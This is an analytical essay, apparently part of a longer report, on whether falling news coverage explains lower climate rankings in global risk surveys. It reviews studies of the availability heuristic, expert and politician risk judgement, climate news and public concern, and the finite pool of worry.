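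On this view, media effects should be relatively strong in the GRPS. The Forum asks about harm to the whole world, which respondents can't check against direct experience, whereas Allianz asks about risks to business, where managers can draw on their experience of closed factories and late deliveries. If news had lowered concern about climate in 2025, the fall should have been larger in the GRPS than in the Allianz survey. The published rankings don't show a clear difference, since climate-related risks slipped only a place or two on both lists. But this is a weak test, because ranks are crude and the lists contain different risks.

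Pachur's results don't fit the hypothesis neatly either. The number of people who die of a disease each year is a fact about society, so media coverage should have affected estimates of it. Perhaps people treat a question about numbers as a request for evidence, and a question about how serious a problem is as a request for an overall impression. The studies of death estimates can't test this because they asked only about numbers.

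In *Risk perception and the media* (2000), Wåhlberg and Sjöberg reviewed the broader evidence and concluded that the media were probably not a strong cause of how people perceive risk, especially risk to themselves. They didn't rule out an influence, but thought that researchers and commentators had often assumed one without showing it.

Two studies that Pachur cites show why the evidence is mixed. Englander and colleagues (1986) found that Americans and Hungarians perceived risks differently, in ways consistent with each country's media coverage. But the countries also differed in politics, industry and the hazards people faced. Sjöberg and colleagues (1996) tracked changes over time and found no link between changes in coverage and changes in risk perception. Tracking changes over time is closer to the question about climate rankings, which also concerns changes, and it removes constant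 differences between countries. The result counts against the news explanation, though a single null result can't rule out a small effect.

### From causes of death to global risks

Respondents to the GRPS can hardly use the method that best predicted estimates in Pachur's analysis, which was recalling cases among people they knew. Suppose a person knows 200 people, and two causes of death kill 20 and 100 people per million each year. Over 30 years, that person should expect to lose 0.12 acquaintances to the first cause and 0.6 to the second. Most people would know of no case of the first, and many would know of none of either. Recalling such cases helps people judge the risk of heart disease but not of rare causes of death, and nobody has personal cases of ice sheet collapse to recall.

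If people set media examples aside because they have better ones, they may rely more on the news when they have nothing else. But survey respondents can also draw on scientific reports, their own work and conversations with colleagues. Some also have professional data, which is why researchers have run separate tests on physicians and insurance underwriters. The experiments on causes of death can't show which of these sources a survey respondent would use, because their participants judged ordinary dangers in their own countries.

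Rating severity is also different from estimating frequency. Suppose ten floods strike in a year. Nine kill five people each and one kills 500. If foreign newspapers report only the largest, their readers will underestimate the number of floods and overestimate how deadly a typical one is. The true average is 54.5 deaths, but the only flood they know about killed 500. Less coverage of small disasters could therefore lower estimates of frequency while leaving severity scores unchanged or even raising them. Since GRPS respondents seem to mix likelihood into their severity scores, the two effects might partly cancel out.

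The ten-year question resembles these experiments even less. Tversky and Kahneman state that their experiments concern frequencies, or probabilities that people can easily treat as frequencies. For events without a track record, they suggest that people judge probability by how easily they can imagine a way for the event to happen. News, novels and scientific briefings can all supply such scenarios, and a vivid one may stay in mind long after the coverage has stopped, which would be another reason for the ten-year list to stay steady through a year with little climate news. A respondent who relied on the scientific evidence for warming and ignored newspapers would give the same steady answers.

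Dread is the remaining possible explanation. The Swiss results suggest that it should affect ratings of severity more than estimates of deaths, but it doesn't explain the Forum's ranking very well. Nuclear hazards are among the most dreaded in psychological research on risk, yet respondents ranked the item that includes them far below pollution on the two-year list.

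## Studies of how experts and politicians judge risk

Most research on availability has used students or members of the public, whereas the Forum surveys people it considers experts and leaders. Expertise might make them less prone to availability bias, because people who work with a risk can draw on figures and cases from outside the news. Studies of physicians and insurers suggest that expertise helps somewhat, and that how much it helps depends on the kind of work people do.

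### Physicians and the diseases they see

Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues (1983), in *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments*, asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates to judge the risk of several diseases. The physicians were substantially more accurate, but they still systematically overestimated the risks, and their errors followed a different pattern from the students'.

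The researchers then looked at whether errors could come from how much medical journals wrote about each disease or how often participants had met people suffering from it. Physicians rely on medical journals roughly as other people rely on newspapers, so the journal measure comes close to testing a news effect on experts. Physicians gave higher estimates for diseases with more journal coverage, even after the researchers adjusted for true death rates.

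The link to journal coverage did not hold up in a path analysis, which separates the routes by which one thing might affect another. Journals may, for example, print more about diseases that physicians often treat, so a physician who relied only on experience with patients could still seem to be following the journals. The analysis couldn't rule out that coverage had no effect, but with only 23 physicians, it could easily have missed a modest one.

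The results for personal encounters were clearer. Physicians and students both gave higher estimates for diseases they had encountered more often. Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues suggest that the two groups may think in much the same way but make different errors because they see different cases.

Cases seen at work can mislead as badly as cases in the news. Suppose 1,000 people catch an infection and five die. If 50 of them, including all five who die, go to hospital, the hospital's physicians see a death rate of 10% when the true rate is 0.5%. Physicians who judge the danger by these patients could overestimate it twentyfold, even if they remember every case correctly.

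An insurer who handles flood claims is in a similar position. The claims keep arriving whether or not newspapers report the floods, so the insurer's rating of extreme weather should stay fairly steady when coverage falls, even if that rating is too high. A GRPS respondent who never deals with floods has no such cases to draw on.

### Life underwriters and lay people

Life underwriters, who assess applicants for life insurance, deal with the risk of death every working day. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments of risk*, compared underwriters of varying experience with students. Both groups judged how likely a person is to die from a condition, and how likely someone who already has it is to die from it. The two are related:

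P(dying from a condition) = P(getting it) × P(dying from it, if you get it)

Rabies shows the difference. Hardly anyone in western Europe dies of it, but almost everyone who develops symptoms does.

Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order on both measures, and both overestimated the probabilities. The students did no worse than the underwriters at estimating each probability directly, but the underwriters did better at comparing conditions in pairs and saying how many times more likely one was to kill than the other. Even in these comparisons, both groups underestimated the gaps. For example, someone might say that one condition killed 20 times as many people as another when the true figure was 100.

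The underwriters' and students' direct estimates of the chance of dying were too high by a similar degree for almost every condition. Errors this uniform can leave a ranking intact, and they would be unexpected if a few vivid causes of death had distorted the estimates. But the study didn't compare heavily reported causes with neglected ones, so it can't show how much either group relied on the news.

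The underwriters' small advantage is surprising, given their job. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, blame a lack of feedback. A customer may die 20 years into a 25-year policy, too late for anyone to learn from the decision to insure them. Companies therefore assess junior underwriters by how closely their judgements match those of senior colleagues, which teaches them to agree whether or not the seniors are right.

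This is another reason for caution about AXA's expert ranking, since most of the 2025 panel were colleagues who may have learned to agree in the same way. But their position differs slightly from that of life underwriters, because an insurer learns the cost of a storm within months.

### Do experts judge risk better than the public?

Research that Paul Slovic and colleagues published in 1985 did much to establish the belief that experts' judgments of risk follow death tolls more closely than lay people's do. Fifteen experts and three groups of lay people rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery and nuclear power. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups.

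In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (2001), Rowe and Wright reviewed this study and eight others and found little empirical evidence that experts' judgements of risk differ from the public's or are more accurate. They examined whether each study had checked answers against real outcomes, whether the task matched the experts' knowledge, and whether the two groups differed in ways other than expertise.

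Most of the nine studies fail on the first point. Wright and colleagues explain that only the 1985 study had measured whether experts or lay people were closer to the truth, and that its lay participants may have understood the question differently. The experts seem to have taken "risk" to mean yearly deaths. Lay people may also have considered whether a danger was voluntary or controllable, which would have lowered the correlation between their ratings and deaths even if they knew the death toll.

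The GRPS has the same weakness because it lets respondents decide what makes a risk severe. An economist who thinks mainly about lost output and a doctor who thinks mainly about deaths could agree on every fact about heatwaves and still score them differently.

Later studies tested specialists such as toxicologists and nuclear scientists, who generally saw less risk than the public did. Rowe and Wright object that social and demographic differences could have produced the gap. If most of the toxicologists in a study are men, and men tend to rate chemical risks lower than women do, the toxicologists will appear less worried even if their expertise has no effect on their judgment. The same doubt applies when AXA's experts and its public sample rank climate differently.

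Rowe and Wright's conclusion is probably a little too strong. Wright and colleagues' list of nine studies leaves out the one on physicians, which did check answers against true death rates and found that the experts did substantially better. Rowe and Wright also co-wrote both the underwriter study and the 2009 chapter that supports their review, so the three publications are not independent. Overall, the evidence suggests that experts can be better judges of risk, but that job titles don't reliably show when they are.

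### When expertise helps

Weather forecasters are the best example of experts who judge probabilities well. Researchers test this by measuring calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days, it rains on about 70 of them. Wright and colleagues cite a 1985 evaluation in which US National Weather Service forecasters were more accurate than the available statistical methods for some types of weather.

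Forecasters repeatedly answer the same kind of question, with a great deal of data, and soon find out whether they were right. They also express uncertainty as a percentage every day, so they are used to doing what a researcher asks of them. Wright and colleagues argue that expert judgement is good when the task falls within a person's professional experience and the work allows them to learn from results. They think these conditions explain why an earlier review by Bolger and Wright found good performance by experts in six studies and poor performance in nine.

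Repetition alone doesn't make people better at judging how often something happens. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet they were no better than other people at estimating how often certain hands occur, apparently because they had no reason to keep track.

Feedback can also mislead when a prediction changes the outcome. In an example from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, a busy waiter gives poor service to customers who look unlikely to tip well, receives poor tips and concludes that the guess was right. Warnings about global risks can instead prevent the harm they predict. If experts warn of floods and a government builds defences that work, the warning may look like a false alarm.

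GRPS respondents can hardly learn from their earlier answers, because nobody can check severity scores against later events, and answers about the next ten years would take a decade to test anyway. Wright and colleagues conclude that, for events in the distant future, analysts can only check whether a person's judgements are consistent with one another.

### One respondent and 33 risks

Even a respondent with excellent judgement in one field has to rate many risks outside it. Wright and colleagues doubt that the 15 experts in the 1985 study could have had specialist knowledge of hazards as varied as mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The Forum's list is at least as varied, since it includes asset bubbles, infectious disease and ecosystem collapse.

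Environmental specialists, who made up 9% of the Forum's sample for the 2020 report, could do little to steady the average if everyone else responded to the news. If s is their share of respondents, then:

change in average = s × (change among specialists) + (1 − s) × (change among everyone else)

Suppose specialists make up 9% of those who score extreme weather and don't change their scores, while everyone else lowers theirs by 0.2 points because they have read less about it. The average falls by 0.91 × 0.2, or 0.18 points. Neighbouring risks on the two-year list are roughly a tenth of a point apart, so extreme weather could drop one or two places. Specialists would have to make up half the sample to limit the fall to 0.1 points.

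The 0.2 is only an assumption, since people outside environmental science have sources besides newspapers. The Forum could check how much this matters by comparing specialists' scores with everyone else's from one year to the next.

The World Economic Forum (2024) has itself raised the possibility that recent events bias its respondents. In its 2024 survey, infectious disease ranked 23rd of 34 risks for the next two years and 19th for the next ten, having ranked sixth two years earlier. The Forum wrote that data on epidemics show a fairly constant danger over time, which COVID-19 did not significantly alter, so the change in rank may reflect recency bias, the tendency to rate a risk as more likely soon after living through it.

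A rating that falls while the danger stays constant would support the idea that media attention drives the rankings. But the Forum's article is about experiencing a pandemic, not reading about one, and the Forum also changed its question between the two editions.

No published study appears to have measured how much news GRPS respondents follow, or whether those who follow more of it rate climate differently. The Forum could fairly easily ask respondents which news sources they had used in the past month and how often they had seen stories about several of the risks. A link between climate news and high climate scores would still be ambiguous, because people who worry about climate may seek out stories about it. Surveying the same people each year would help, since the Forum could check whether those who saw less climate news than the year before also lowered their scores.

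Asking respondents whether the news had influenced them would be less useful, because they may not know. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* (2025) describes a questionnaire that asks judges how often they think they use mental shortcuts, including availability. The answers show how judges see their own reasoning, but they can't reveal biases the judges are unaware of.

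### Experiments with legislators

Government officials made up about a tenth of the latest GRPS sample, and researchers have tested elected politicians more directly than they have tested the Forum's other respondents. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same decision problems as members of the public. Two of the researchers report in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that the legislators answered on tablets and laptops during face-to-face interviews of about an hour.

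The *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* report a framing experiment with results for 154 legislators and 1,557 citizens. Participants chose between a certain result and a gamble in response to a disease outbreak, with the same outcomes described as either gains or losses. The other experiments, with results for up to 382 legislators and 4,415 citizens, tested attachment to a failing programme (the sunk-cost fallacy), preference for whichever policy was presented as the status quo, and willingness to wait for a larger benefit.

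| Choice | Legislators | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble when outcomes were gains | 41% | 36% |
| Took the gamble when outcomes were losses | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend a loan programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Chose the economic plan presented as the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum at which they would wait two years for a community centre instead of taking $10 million sooner | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

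Legislators were clearly as sensitive to framing as the public, but the sunk-cost result is less certain. Every participant read about a programme that had lost either $50 million or $200 million, so the experiment doesn't show how many legislators would have voted for more money if nothing had been lost. If the lost money were driving the decision, one might expect the larger loss to make people more willing to continue, but it didn't in either group. Legislators may like government programmes more than other people do, although even those who opposed government intervention voted to extend this one about 81% of the time.

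None of the four experiments tested availability or asked legislators to rate a danger. The closest they came to media pressure was a version of the loan problem set a month before an election, in which reporters asked participants how they would vote. Among legislators, 81% supported the programme in that version and 86% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is evidence about how politicians behave when reporters are watching, but not about whether a month of flood stories would make them think floods more dangerous.

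### Availability among politicians

In *Heuristics and Political Elites' Judgment and Decision Making*, Vis (2019) reviews scattered studies and concludes that they support the idea that political elites use the availability heuristic for complex decisions under uncertainty. She adds that researchers still know relatively little about when elites use it and with what effect.

Politicians can think of an issue for reasons other than news coverage. *The Limitations of Heuristics for Political Elites* reports interviews with legislative staff who judged how important natural resources issues were to their constituents. The staff could recall only a small subset of the constituents concerned. A staff member who takes a call from a mining company every week may think of miners before anglers, even if newspapers write about neither. According to *The availability heuristic political leaders and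 decision making*, most research on foreign policy makes a related assumption, that leaders' personal experiences affect what they recall.

Experiments designed to detect availability bias in politicians have produced weaker results. Vis and Stolwijk's *In 'A League of Their Own?'* compared elected councillors from 27 of the larger Dutch municipalities with university students. Participants chose a policy for dealing with people causing a nuisance in their town, and some had to set a budget first. Setting a budget should have brought cost to mind and made the cheaper policy more popular. It didn't, and among students the expensive option of extra police became more popular instead. The expected bias also did not appear in either group in two other tests of availability.

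These are rather indirect tests. A question about budgets a minute earlier is a much smaller influence than months of news. One of the three tests examined whether adding an inferior option changed people's preferences, which has little to do with recalling examples. Vis and Stolwijk had also planned to include Tversky and Kahneman's word-frequency task, but dropped it after pre-testing showed it would jeopardise the rest of the survey.

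Another of their questions is more relevant to news, though they designed it to test a different bias. They asked councillors how likely their own municipality was to make the headlines of all major newspapers, and asked students the same about Apeldoorn, a city where an attack had happened about ten years before. Students gave lower probabilities than councillors for headlines in general but higher ones for headlines about a terrorist attack. Vis and Stolwijk think the students remembered the earlier attack. If so, a single heavily reported event could affect estimates of risk for a decade.

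However, the two groups were judging different cities, and the councillors may just be less alarmed by danger, since they also gave lower estimates than students for earthquakes and natural disasters. Both groups thought an earthquake in Groningen more likely than a natural disaster anywhere in the eastern Netherlands. Vis and Stolwijk count this as a logical error because they treat Groningen as part of the east. Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes similar errors among experts and lay people, and suggests that either availability or a reliance on stereotypes can cause them.

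Vis and Stolwijk also recorded participants' news consumption, as a measure of their interest in politics, but it didn't explain the difference between the groups on the headlines question. That analysis doesn't test whether heavier coverage of a danger changes how politicians rate it. In *Rules of thumb can lead to politicians misjudging voters' reactions*, Butler and Vis propose to come closer to such a test by comparing decisions that receive a lot of media attention with decisions that receive less, to see whether availability biases are more common in one set than the other.

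## Climate news and public concern over time

Researchers know more about how the public responds to climate news than about how politicians do, because polling organisations have asked people about climate change for decades. Studies of the public can show whether concern follows coverage and which kinds of survey question detect the change, but not what changes the GRPS ranking, because members of the public don't answer that survey.

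### Twelve surveys in 200 European regions

*Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern* (Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak, 2026) combines 12 waves of the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, with weather records and counts of news stories. The surveys covered 620,469 people in 200 regions of 22 countries between 2014 and 2019. The news data covered 1.2 million online articles from 2,481 outlets.

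Eurobarometer respondents were asked to choose the two most important issues facing the EU from a list that included climate change, terrorism, unemployment, inflation and immigration. Peisker and colleagues counted respondents as concerned about climate change if they chose it. The question therefore resembles the GRPS's "name one risk" question more than a measure of worry.

The researchers used fixed effects, a method that here compares each region only with itself in the same calendar year. Comparing different regions would be misleading, because a region with many green voters may have both more climate news and more concern. Suppose 20% of people in a region choose climate change in the spring of 2017 and 23% do in the autumn. The researchers tested whether the weeks before the autumn survey had more climate news, or warmer weather, than the weeks before the spring one. Anything about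 the region that stayed the same throughout 2017, such as its wealth or usual politics, does not affect the comparison. The model also adjusts for the season and for events such as G7 summits, climate protests and European elections.

This method also discards slow changes. Climate concern rose markedly across Europe from 2016, but the model excludes any rise from one year to the next. It uses 2,669 regional survey results from 1,159 combinations of region and year, so it has only two or three results to compare in each. It measures the effect of a few weeks of unusually heavy coverage, which is quite different from the effect of a four-year decline.

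For each survey, Peisker and colleagues averaged news and temperature over four weeks. They gave more weight to outlets whose websites attract many links. They counted a week as unusually warm if it was at least one standard deviation above the region's 1981–2010 average for that time of year. The table gives their main estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from their reported standard errors.

| Link | Estimate | 95% range |
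|---|---|---|
| Unusual warmth to national climate news | 0.130 | −0.02 to 0.28 |
| Unusual warmth to concern, in total | 0.149 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Unusual warmth to concern, with national news held constant | 0.127 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| National climate news to concern | 0.171 | 0.02 to 0.32 |
| Regional climate news to concern | 0.017 | −0.08 to 0.11 |

The estimates are in standard deviations of the variation that remains after the adjustments. If concern in a region typically varied by three percentage points between surveys in the same year, an estimate of 0.171 would mean that a month of unusually heavy national climate news raised concern by about half a percentage point. Temperature and national news together explain only about 3% of the remaining variation in concern.

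Climate stories in regional outlets had no detectable effect. Peisker and colleagues suggest that national outlets may reach more people who are neither worried about climate change nor opposed to the idea, and that small newsrooms may lack the staff to cover the subject well. However, the difference between national and regional outlets is less certain than it looks, because the ranges for the two estimates overlap. If the estimates are roughly independent, they differ by about 1.6 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

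National news also seemed to have a stronger effect when coverage was heavy, and its effect wasn't statistically significant when coverage was low. If this is right, a drop in coverage from a peak would lower concern more than a further drop from a low level. But including this pattern in the model didn't improve its fit, so the evidence for it is weak.

### How much of the weather's effect runs through the news

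A heatwave can raise concern in at least two ways. People lie awake in hot bedrooms, and they read articles that connect the heat with climate change. Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, here the news. The researchers multiply the effect of warmth on national news by the effect of national news on concern:

0.130 × 0.171 ≈ 0.022

Dividing this by the total effect of warmth, 0.149, gives about 15%. The published 95% range is 7% to 31%, and the estimate falls to about 12% when the model includes other environmental news.

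The 15% figure may understate the role of the media as a whole, because the researchers counted only online articles classed as being about climate change. The remaining 85%, the "direct" part, isn't necessarily the effect of personal experience. It would include any effect of a television report on crowded hospitals, or of an article about a record June that never mentioned the climate. British newspapers, at least, have published many such articles.

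The effect through the news may also be less certain than the published range suggests. Peisker and colleagues obtained that range by resampling their data 10,000 times. The standard errors in their main models allow for regions of one country moving together in a given year, and a rough calculation from them gives a range of −0.01 to 0.05, so the effect could be zero. The weakest step in this calculation is the link from warmth to news, which the researchers could estimate only for the weeks before surveys. In the full weekly data, warm spells consistently increased climate coverage, which makes that link more believable.

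The link from news to concern has a different weakness, which is that climate coverage doesn't vary more or less at random, as temperature does within a year. Political events can raise both coverage and concern, making it look as if the news caused the concern. If a prime minister proposes a carbon tax, for example, newspapers will report it, and voters may come to see climate change as a pressing issue because their neighbours are arguing about the tax.

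Peisker and colleagues calculated that the estimated effect through the news would disappear if such a hidden factor produced a correlation of just 0.1 between the unexplained parts of coverage and concern. A factor that accounted for a tenth of the unexplained variation in each would be enough. They think the result is unlikely to be spurious, but a busy month in national politics could plausibly have an effect that large.

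They had more success ruling out the reverse explanation, that editors print climate stories because readers are already concerned. Higher concern in a region was followed by more climate news in regional outlets but not in national ones. Since only national news was linked to concern, reader demand probably doesn't explain the link.

### When politicians move both coverage and concern

American researchers measured the political influence that the European study could only partly adjust for. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of how threatening Americans considered climate change from 2002 to 2010. The surveys contained 14 different questions and 84,086 responses, according to an Ohio State University press release, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012). The index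 stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005, rose to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007 and fell below 45 by the end of 2008.

In an interview quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), Brulle described public opinion and media coverage rising together in a "great big sort of hump" around 2007 and 2008. On its own, this pattern would look like good evidence that news drives concern.

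Brulle and colleagues compared media coverage with four other possible causes of public concern: extreme weather, scientific information, advocacy campaigns, and elite cues, meaning signals from political leaders about what to think. They measured elite cues by counting congressional press statements, votes and hearings on climate change. They also included unemployment, economic output, oil prices and American war deaths.

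According to passages quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, the two strongest influences on public concern were statements by Democrats in favour of climate action, which raised it, and votes by Republicans against environmental bills, which lowered it. The economy also had a large effect. Concern was higher when there was more coverage, but the amount of coverage depended largely on politicians and the economy.

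A small calculation shows how misleading the simple link between news and concern can be in that situation. Measure everything in standard deviations, and let a be the effect of political statements on coverage, b their effect on concern by other routes, and c the effect of coverage on concern. If nothing else connects them, then:

correlation between coverage and concern = c + a × b

With a = 0.7, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the correlation is 0.45. A researcher who ignored politics would overestimate the effect of coverage by a factor of 4.5.

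But politicians' statements and news coverage overlap more than the equation suggests. Few people read congressional press releases. Most Americans learn what senators think from the news, so the "other routes" in b must include news stories too. Counting articles doesn't capture the difference between a month in which both parties call climate change a threat and a month in which one calls it a hoax. Brulle and colleagues' results suggest that the number of stories matters less than what leaders are saying in them.

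In some cases, more news may even reduce concern. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of American conservatives' scepticism about climate change. It had no influence on their doubts about evolution, which politicians presumably discuss much less. Tesler also used comparisons over time and between countries, and an experiment, to show that political cues affect opinion on global warming.

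The American time series covers only 36 quarters, which is very little data for separating so many influences that rose and fell together. When Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's level of concern to their model, to allow for effects that carry over, none of the other variables remained statistically significant. They left this adjustment out of their main results, arguing that it can hide real effects in data of this kind.

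The findings on weather conflict, which is a further reason for caution. Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, report that droughts, hurricanes, heatwaves and floods had no effect on concern. But when two of the three researchers extended the analysis to the end of 2013, using a model that also traced what influenced coverage, they found that weather did have an effect. Elite cues still influenced concern, and coverage still depended largely on elite cues and the economy. The European study also found an effect of weather, perhaps because it compared regions. A heatwave in Texas may alarm Texans without noticeably changing average concern across the United States.

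Political signals could affect the GRPS more directly than they affect the public, because its respondents include officials and executives who deal with governments. Most of the decline in climate coverage since 2021 came before the American government changed course in January 2025, but the Forum's two-year environmental scores fell afterward.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

War and recession also lowered Americans' concern about climate change, according to Brulle and Jenkins. The finite pool of worry, the idea that people can worry about only so much at once, would explain this. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to account for changes in environmental concern.

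A strict version of the hypothesis would say that a person's worries always add up to the same total. Testing this directly would require repeatedly measuring every worry a person has, which is hardly feasible (Marasco, 2023). Researchers therefore test a simpler prediction, that people who become more worried about one danger become less worried about another. The rival prediction, affect generalisation, is that worry about one danger spreads to others.

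Survey questions that limit how many issues people can name may produce the same pattern even if the hypothesis is false. Imagine a man who rates his worry about climate change at 7 out of 10, unemployment at 6 and terrorism at 4. Asked for the two most important issues, he names climate change and unemployment. A year later he rates terrorism at 9, unemployment at 8 and climate change still at 7. He now leaves out climate change, although he is as worried about it as before and his total worry has risen.

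Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of COVID-19 lockdown. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three didn't change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans.

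Attention to climate fell during the pandemic, with the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" dropping 56%, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Yet when respondents had to choose the bigger future threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19. As threats to the UK alone, the two were almost level.

Evensen and colleagues also asked whether people had read or heard about various climate stories over the past year, including the Australian wildfires, British floods and the youth climate strikes. None of the answers was significantly related to whether a person's view of the seriousness of climate change had shifted. These questions measure individual news exposure more directly than a national count of articles does. They are still crude, because someone who saw a single headline about the wildfires would give the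 same answer as someone who followed them for weeks.

The average could also have stayed steady because two effects cancelled out. Between the surveys, large climate protests and the UK's adoption of a legal net-zero emissions target might have raised concern, and the pandemic might then have lowered it. The researchers doubt this, because COVID-19 affected people's lives so much more than those events did. They also note that they measured beliefs more than feelings, although the hypothesis is about feelings.

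Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, asked people in the United States, Italy and China about attention and worry separately. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about it did not. Their early poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 got more attention in the news, climate change and terrorism got less, while economic problems got more.

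When individuals became more worried about COVID-19, they also tended to become more worried about climate change. This fits affect generalisation, but it may also be that someone who answers in an anxious week gives every danger a higher score.

Sisco and colleagues conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. If a new crisis draws attention away from climate change without reducing worry about it, climate should rank lower in surveys that ask people to pick one or two issues, but keep its score in surveys that ask them to rate each danger separately.

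*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) suggests the same about people living through a war. It analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about experiencing extreme weather linked to climate change within three years, compared with 44% of those least affected. The difference remained after adjustments for age, sex and region. But the researchers had no answers from before the war, and some people tend to choose the ends of a scale, so a respondent who answered "10 out of 10" about the war may also have been more inclined to answer "very worried" about the weather.

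Other results support the idea of a finite pool of worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite studies in which climate concern fell during the recession that began in 2008, and one that found a small fall in Norway during the pandemic. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after adjustments for climate coverage and disasters. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. However, the surges may have changed who tweeted about the climate, or what people felt was decent to complain about in public, rather than how worried they were.

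Direct measures of worry deserve more weight than tweets, and most of them changed little or rose during the pandemic. The evidence from the recession is harder to dismiss. Perhaps losing a job affects climate concern in a way that illness doesn't, because climate policy seems expensive to people short of money. Evensen and colleagues suggest instead that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry by 2020, which would make older findings a poor guide to the present.

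### Fear of nuclear war in Italy

Few people have experienced nuclear war, so their sense of the danger, as with many global risks, must come largely from the news, politicians and films. Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (*Apocalypse now or later?*, 2024) surveyed 397 Italians three times between March and July 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They also analysed the headlines of major Italian online newspapers in three 15-day periods.

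The researchers asked separately how likely people thought a nuclear war was and how they felt about it. War-related headlines became steadily less common over the period, and people's estimates of the likelihood also fell steadily. Their feelings instead resembled the emotional tone of the headlines, which became less fearful and more joyful between March and May. Women and older people perceived a higher risk at the start, and their perceptions changed more slowly.

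The availability heuristic predicts this pattern, in which people judge a risk as more likely when there are more stories about it. The pattern also suggests why news might affect one kind of survey answer and not another. GRPS respondents seem to mix likelihood into their severity scores. If they do, a fall in coverage could lower those scores without making anyone less afraid of climate change.

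But the danger itself was probably changing. Lauriola and colleagues cite a chronology of official statements in which Russian nuclear threats and Western responses peaked in February and March and had faded by July. Italians who followed those statements had good reason to lower their estimates, and editors had good reason to print fewer stories. With only three points in time, any two things that declined steadily would also match. Lauriola and colleagues call their finding a parallel between news and perceptions, which is all the design can support. Comparing heavy and light readers of war news would have been more revealing, particularly if the heavy readers' estimates had fallen further as coverage declined.

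### Concern since coverage peaked in 2021

The decline in climate coverage since 2021 seems like a good test of these findings. In *La planète brûle. Les médias regardent ailleurs* (2026), Kulikova and Boykoff write that coverage has fallen much further in Europe than worldwide. They cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which 85% of Europeans still called climate change a serious problem, and argue that other issues have overshadowed the subject without making it disappear. The article's introduction even describes concern as rising.

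The 85% figure shows that concern remained widespread after four years of declining coverage, but a single figure can't show whether concern rose, fell or stayed the same. It is also easy to agree that climate change is a "serious problem". Someone who considered it the world's worst danger in 2021, and now considers it one of several, would give the same answer both times.

The Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2025* (2025) offers better evidence on the trend, because it follows attitudes over time in eight countries. It reports that public views, attitudes and engagement with climate information have stagnated. If news had a strong effect on concern, concern should have fallen instead.

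This doesn't necessarily count against a news effect, because concern might have risen if coverage had stayed high. The weather has become more alarming in the meantime. August 2026, for example, was the warmest August on record worldwide. In the European estimates for 2014 to 2019, one unit of unusual warmth raised concern by 0.127 apart from any effect through national news, and one unit less national news lowered it by 0.171. If both happened together, concern would fall by only 0.044, too little for most surveys to detect. Those estimates describe changes over a few weeks, so they can't be used to calculate the effect of four years of thinner coverage, but they show how concern could stay flat even if the news had a real effect.

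Brulle and colleagues found that communication affected climate opinion only briefly, according to The Journalist's Resource. If readers respond to a burst of stories and then get used to the new level of coverage, concern could follow coverage from month to month and still show no lasting decline after 2021.

The kind of question offers a further explanation. The table sets out what each survey asked and how the answers moved.

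| Evidence | What people judged | News or attention | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peisker and colleagues | Two most important issues now | More national climate news | Climate named more often |
| Evensen and colleagues | Seriousness of climate change | Share of climate tweets down 56% | Almost unchanged |
| Sisco and colleagues | Worry about climate change | Less attention to climate | No fall |
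| Lauriola and colleagues | Likelihood of nuclear war | Fewer war headlines | Lower |
| Reuters Institute | Climate views and attitudes | Climate coverage down since 2021 | Stagnant |
| AXA's public survey, 2026 | Biggest risks over five to ten years | Climate coverage down | Climate still first |

Answers to questions about immediate priorities seem to respond to the news more than answers to questions about how serious climate change is, as agenda setting would predict. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the studies also differ in country, period and method. None of the studies in the table asked the same people both kinds of question while coverage was changing.

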